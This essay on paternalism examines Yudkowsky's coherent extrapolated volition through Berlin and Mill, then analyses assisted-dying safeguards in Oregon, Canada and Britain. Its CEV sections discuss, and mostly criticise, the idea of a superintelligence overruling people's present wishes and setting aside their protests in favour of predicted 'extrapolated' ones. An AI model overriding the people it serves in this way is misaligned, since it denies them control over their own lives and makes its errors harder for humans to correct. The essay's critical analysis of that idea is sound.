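Conly's argument is most convincing for habits that people regret year after year. It gives little support to operating on Margaret, who has made no mistake about how to reach her ends. She is deciding how much another few years are worth to her compared with weeks in intensive care, and Conly doesn't want the state to choose people's ends for them. Henry's case is harder, because if most people in his position were later glad that somebody had stopped them, Conly would have a reason to stop him too, at least for a while.

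### The real self and the actual one

In his lecture *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1958), Isaiah Berlin warned against justifying coercion by dividing a person into a "real" self, which is rational and wants what is good, and an everyday self full of passing desires. Someone who makes this division can claim that coercing the everyday self gives the real self what it wants. Berlin accepted that coercing people for their own good might sometimes be justified, but he objected to the further claim that they have "really" agreed to it and so are not being coerced.

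Suppose two surgeons each operate on Margaret against her will. One admits that he overruled her to prolong her life. The other says that he did what she really wanted, because a better-informed Margaret would have asked for the operation. Both overruled her and owe her a justification, but only the first recognizes this.

Berlin's warning applies to CEV because CEV describes an extrapolated wish as the person's own volition. That description seems natural when the wish is for box B, but much less so when the present Fred would find the wish incomprehensible. Yudkowsky says that a CEV would have no moral authority and that he would not be obliged to change his opinions to match it. Yet he also calls it silly and even harmful for people to argue with their own extrapolated volition, because they would be rationalising against a good answer. This reasoning assumes that the extrapolated self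 is right and the actual self is making excuses.

One reply is that Berlin's tyrants invented a "real self" that suited them, whereas the AI would work from Fred's actual mind. This difference is important if the AI predicts his preferences accurately. But even an accurate prediction of what Fred would want under other conditions does not settle whether anyone may act on it against his present wishes.

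### Why a genie may do what a friend may not

Yudkowsky has a rule close to Mill's for dealings between humans. A helpful person should not extrapolate a friend's wishes beyond the point where the friend would readily agree. If Fred says "I've heard the argument and I still disagree," the helper should accept his answer. Yudkowsky's reasons are that people extrapolate one another's wishes unreliably and have evolved too strong a tendency to interfere in other people's lives "for their own good." He allows exceptions, such as parents and their children.

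Yudkowsky does not apply this limit to a superintelligence. He doubts that we would be helping Fred by giving him a genie that tries to explain why his wish is dangerous but grants it once he indignantly orders it to stop talking back. He sees little moral difference between murder by genie bottle and murder by bullet, and concludes that genies and humans need different precautions.

His argument for the exemption seems to rest on three premises:

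1. People should stop when a friend disagrees because they extrapolate badly and are too inclined to interfere.
2. A superintelligence would extrapolate well and would have no such inclination.
3. There is no other reason to stop.

Few people would dispute what Yudkowsky says about human failings. But his claim about superintelligence describes what a designer hopes to build, and he says he would not trust any design until he saw that it worked. The people checking the design would be as inclined to interfere as everyone else. If the AI and Fred disagree about what Fred wants, Fred's protest is some of the best evidence that the AI has made a mistake, so an AI that is allowed to set such protests aside is harder to correct.

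The third premise is the least plausible, because Mill's point about a person's own way of living applies even when an adviser never errs. Suppose a cardiologist has correctly predicted whether each of a thousand patients would be glad of an operation. If he predicts that Margaret would be glad of one, most people would still expect him to ask her and accept her answer.

In *What I Think, If Not Why* (2008), Yudkowsky writes that his most painful memories are of times when other people thought they knew better and tried to do things on his behalf. He would like a superintelligence to fade into the background, but he would not program this preference, or his other values, into it. In the comments, the economist Robin Hanson replied that many people would regard an attempt to build an AI that takes over the world as an act of war against them, no matter how many people's wants the AI considered.

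The genie example also supports only part of what CEV would do. It suggests that it can be wrong to give someone a power that will destroy him, much as it is wrong to lend a car to a drunk friend. That is a reason to refuse Fred's fatal wish, but CEV would also act on the wishes he would have had.

Moreover, the rule for friends applies to someone who has heard the argument. Yudkowsky guesses that a CEV would hurt people by arguing with them or even displaying its reasoning, because they should work out their own philosophies. A CEV could then overrule Fred because of an argument that nobody had shown him.

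Yudkowsky's best reply is that people's extrapolated wishes may include a wish that the AI not overrule them. If humanity's extrapolated volition was for the AI not to act on it, the AI would replace itself with something people preferred, or shut down. Many people would probably still want to make their own mistakes after learning more, and CEV could then respect that wish without anyone programming Mill's principle into it.

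This works for people whose present and extrapolated selves agree about who should decide. But suppose Margaret now wants nobody to overrule her about her own body, while a wiser Margaret, who knows how often patients regret refusing treatment, would want to be overruled. The AI then has permission only from the wiser Margaret, who may never exist. Odysseus, by contrast, was tied up on orders he had actually given earlier.

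The decision would not be Margaret's alone either, since CEV acts on what many people's wishes have in common. Yudkowsky concedes that if libertarianism is correct, he is wrong to design an initial dynamic that allows coercion. But he is unsure that it is correct, and he thinks much of human nature would disappear if nobody could affect anyone else without consent. A narrower rule could avoid that loss by forbidding the AI only to overrule an informed adult about her own body. He would presumably object that this rule was still the programmers' guess and would be hard to remove. The rule would let Margaret decide for herself, even if her refusal was a mistake and she died of it.

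The problem arises less often when the AI does less. Yudkowsky guesses that people would want a CEV to give civilisation emergency first aid, not to decide their futures. An AI that invented a pill for heart failure and let each patient accept or refuse it would never have to overrule Margaret.

### How assisted-dying laws check a wish

Legislators have already had to decide what to do about people like Henry. Most safeguards in assisted-dying laws are forms of soft paternalism. They are meant to check whether a patient understands her choice and keeps to it, and whether someone is pressuring her.

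Oregon's law allows a doctor to prescribe a lethal drug for an adult who can make and communicate health care decisions and has a terminal illness that will lead to death within six months (Oregon Health Authority, *Oregon Death with Dignity Act 2025 Data Summary*, 2026). A second doctor must confirm that the patient qualifies, and the patient takes the drug herself. The law requires repeated requests and a waiting period, but since 2020 it has exempted patients likely to die within 15 days of their first request. In 2025, 193 of the 637 people who received a prescription had an exemption. Doctors sent only two qualifying patients for a psychological or psychiatric evaluation.

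In Canada, where the practice is called medical assistance in dying (MAID), a doctor or nurse practitioner usually gives the drug. According to Health Canada's *Sixth Annual Report on Medical Assistance in Dying in Canada* (2025), the patient must have a "grievous and irremediable medical condition," be capable of deciding, and ask voluntarily after learning about other ways to relieve her suffering. She need not be close to death. If she isn't, at least 90 days must pass between her assessment and her death, Ireland (2026) notes in *Medical assistance in dying has been legal for 10 years in Canada*.

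Canadian practitioners reported 22,535 requests for assisted death that reached an outcome in 2024. Of these, 16,499 led to an assisted death, 4,017 people died of something else first, 1,327 were ineligible, and 692 withdrew. The most common reason for ineligibility, in 425 cases, was that the person could not make decisions about their health. Practitioners found that only 45 requests, about one in 500, were not voluntary, for example because of external pressure. Such pressure may be rare, or assessors may seldom detect it. The figure is also a minimum, because assessors don't have to check the other requirements once a patient fails one.

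The withdrawals suggest that the checks help some people. In 315 cases the person accepted another way to relieve their suffering, and in 196 they decided against MAID after learning more about it. Sixty-eight people changed their minds immediately before the procedure. In 55 cases, people who mattered to the patient did not support MAID, which suggests that others can also press someone to stay alive.

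Some patients want the option of an assisted death more than they want to die. In Oregon, 100 of the people who received a prescription in 2025 never took the drug and died of other causes. In Canada, 1,661 of those who died before receiving medical assistance in dying (MAID) had never chosen a date. Health Canada cites research suggesting that approval alone can relieve distress by giving patients a sense of control. An AI that recorded each request as a preference for death would misread these people.

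### Patients who fear being a burden

Henry's reason is common among people who die under Oregon's law. The state's official figures record the concerns of patients who took the drug, and a patient can have several.

| Year of death | Deaths from the drug | Concerned about being a burden | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1998–2023 | 2,870 | 1,353 | 47.1% |
| 2024 | 421 | 174 | 41.3% |
| 2025 | 400 | 159 | 39.8% |

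BioEdge (2026) reports that a review by three British researchers found this concern had become more common over 25 years. The two latest figures are below the long-run average, so the rise may have ended. BioEdge also complains that nobody can verify Oregon's statistics, because officials destroy the source records after each annual report.

The figures can't show how many of the 159 would have wanted to live if they hadn't felt like a burden. In the same year, 89% of patients were concerned about losing autonomy, and 37% about pain. A woman with terminal cancer may be in pain, dread losing control of her body, and worry about her husband's bad back. A law that turned away everyone who mentioned being a burden would exclude her as well as Henry. Canada's requirement that the request be voluntary doesn't distinguish between them either, since a person can feel like a burden without anyone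 pressuring her.

Americans United for Life (2026), which campaigns against assisted dying, worries about coercion by relatives. It points out that 21% of Oregon's patients had no medical professional or volunteer with them when they took the drug, though this excludes 90 of the 400 patients, for whom Oregon has no information. The figure shows that often no outsider was there to notice coercion, but not that coercion took place.

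Many disability-rights critics would object to assisted dying even if no relative ever coerced anyone. Doctors try to prevent the suicide of a healthy man of 40 who says his life is not worth living, but a Canadian doctor may be able to help a severely disabled man of 40 die if he says the same. The critics argue that the law therefore endorses the belief that a disabled life is worth less. They add that a society may fail to provide the carers and housing he needs, and then treat his despair as a free choice. Of the people who received medical assistance in dying (MAID) in Canada in 2024 and answered a question about disability, 61.5% of those who were not close to death reported a disability, compared with 31.6% of those who were.

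Supporters of access can answer that disabled people have long had to put up with others deciding what is good for them, and that a special ban would continue this. A ban would also leave a man who lacks a carer in the same bad conditions, with one option fewer. Health Canada reports that only 0.1% of people who received MAID had needed disability support services without getting them, but this figure would not count someone whose services fell far short of what he needed.

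The critics show why the authorities should offer help before accepting a wish to die, and why it matters whether that help is adequate. But if a disabled person has had adequate help and still wants to die, their disability is no reason to give their judgement less weight than anyone else's.

### The law in late 2026

Canada extended medical assistance in dying (MAID) in 2021 to people who are not close to death, but temporarily excluded those whose only condition is a mental illness. Bill C-41, which the government introduced in October 2026, would stop this exclusion from expiring and allow people to request MAID in advance. According to The Canadian Press' *Liberal MAID committee chair wants separate votes for mental illness, diseases* (2026), members of parliament voted 225 to 89 in November to send the bill to committee. Unless both houses approve it before 17 March 2027, people whose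 only condition is a mental illness will become eligible.

A parliamentary committee had recommended the indefinite exclusion in June. CityNews' *Liberals to outline plans on assisted dying ahead of mental illness expansion* (2026) reports that witnesses told the committee nobody can reliably determine when a mental illness is irremediable. Several senators on the committee disagreed with its report and called the process flawed and biased.

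The other half of the bill resembles the case of Odysseus. A woman with early dementia could ask for an assisted death that a doctor would carry out after she had lost the capacity to consent. Patients normally have to consent at the time of the procedure. Advocates quoted in CityNews' *Liberals set to table bill restricting access to MAID* (2026) say this leads some people to die earlier than they want, while they can still consent. In 2024, 107 Canadians who had asked for MAID lost the capacity to consent and died without receiving MAID.

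Krista Carr, head of the disability group Inclusion Canada, opposes the change. In a statement quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Canada Slams Brakes On Euthanasia For Mental Illness Indefinitely* (2026), she says, "Consent at the time is the most basic protection a person has." Her objection is strongest when the woman's wishes have changed. Odysseus expected to be himself again once the ship had passed the Sirens, and he could then judge whether the crew had done right. The woman with dementia will never be able to make that judgment, and she may now be content with a life she once dreaded.

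The bill partly addresses this problem by giving a present "no" priority over an earlier "yes." *Liberals cut off debate on Bill C-41*, from the conservative outlet Rebel News, reports that a practitioner could not proceed if the patient showed "refusal or resistance" by words, sounds or gestures. A practitioner with doubts would have to wait 30 days before trying again. But somebody still has to decide what a gesture means, and a contented patient who no longer understands the question may not resist.

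In England and Wales, assisting a suicide remains a crime under the Suicide Act 1961. In June 2025 the House of Commons approved a private member's bill that would have let terminally ill adults with less than six months to live seek help to die if two doctors and a panel of experts agreed. The bill then went to the House of Lords. Vachon (2026), a critic of assisted dying, wrote in October in *Canada’s MAiD Regime Faces a Reckoning* that a private member's bill in Britain was "recently defeated."

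### What a delay costs

An assisted death is irreversible, which is a good reason to wait before acting on a wish to die, but not to wait forever. Suppose Henry would live for another 1,000 days. If he would come to want those days, an assisted death now costs him 1,000 points. If his wish is settled, each day of waiting costs him 2 points in suffering. Let p be the chance that the wish is settled, and d the chance that a wait of t days reveals a mistaken wish. The expected cost of waiting and then acting on the wish, if he still has it, is

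p × 2t + (1 − p) × (1 − d) × 1,000

The table uses invented values for d. In the last row nobody ever acts on the wish, so there are no mistaken deaths.

| Wait | Mistaken wishes revealed | Cost if 80% of such wishes are settled | Cost if 20% are settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 200 | 800 |
| 14 days | 50% | 122 | 406 |
| 90 days | 80% | 184 | 196 |
| 1 year | 90% | 604 | 226 |
| For ever | – | 1,600 | 400 |

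If most such wishes are settled, two weeks is the best of these waits, and a year is worse than no wait. If most are mistaken, 90 days is best, and a complete ban is better than acting at once but about twice as bad as the 90-day wait.

In the 80% column, each extra day of delay does 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 points of harm on average, and revealing every mistake would prevent 200 points of harm. Another day is therefore worthwhile only if it reveals at least 0.8% of the mistakes. The first two weeks reveal about 3.6% a day, but the next 76 days reveal only about 0.4% a day, so waiting through them does more harm than good.

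The same calculation explains Oregon's exemption. If Henry had only 20 days to live, a mistaken death would lose him at most 20 points. If 80% of such wishes are settled, acting at once would lose 4 points on average, and waiting 14 days would lose about 24. If a life had infinite value, no amount of suffering could justify even a small risk of a mistaken death. But then nobody could respect Margaret's refusal either, since she might be mistaken too.

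The numbers leave out two things that affect how long to wait. Being overruled is a harm in itself to many people, which counts against delay. But good care during the wait can reduce the suffering, and it may reveal more mistakes than time alone. Waiting 90 days will harm Henry less, and his doctors will learn more from it, if they control his pain and find him a carer than if they merely send him home.

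Canada's dispute over MAID for mental illness is partly about these quantities. Lisa Marr, a retired paramedic who describes her case in CityNews' *'A stab in the back'* (2026), has been mentally ill for more than fifty years and has seen over twenty psychiatrists. She thinks people who cannot get better after years of treatment should have the option of MAID. Sanjeev Sockalingam, chief medical officer of a large mental health centre in Toronto, answers that prognoses can change even when an illness has seemed resistant to treatment, and that it is very hard to predict who will recover. In effect, he thinks p is lower than it looks and waiting may still reveal a lot.

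Tim Holland, a doctor who provides MAID, accepts that it can be harder to judge whether depression is irremediable than whether metastatic lung cancer is. But he says doctors disagree about some cancers too, and can make the judgement in both cases. If he is right, uncertainty is a reason to assess people like Marr for longer and more carefully, but not to refuse to assess them.

Marr considers an exclusion with no end date a ban. Sockalingam would at least end it if there were agreed, evidence-based criteria for irremediability and for telling a MAID request from suicidal intent, and a well-resourced mental health system. MAiD in Canada, Magennis and Carlson (2026), who support access, note in *Federal Government to Indefinitely Extend Mental Illness Exclusion* that the exclusion was meant to last two years, but the government extended it by one year and then by three before deciding to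 remove the expiry date. Feinberg would let the authorities hold someone back while they find out whether her choice is voluntary. If they have stopped trying to find out, or can learn nothing more by waiting, they can no longer defend the delay as soft paternalism.
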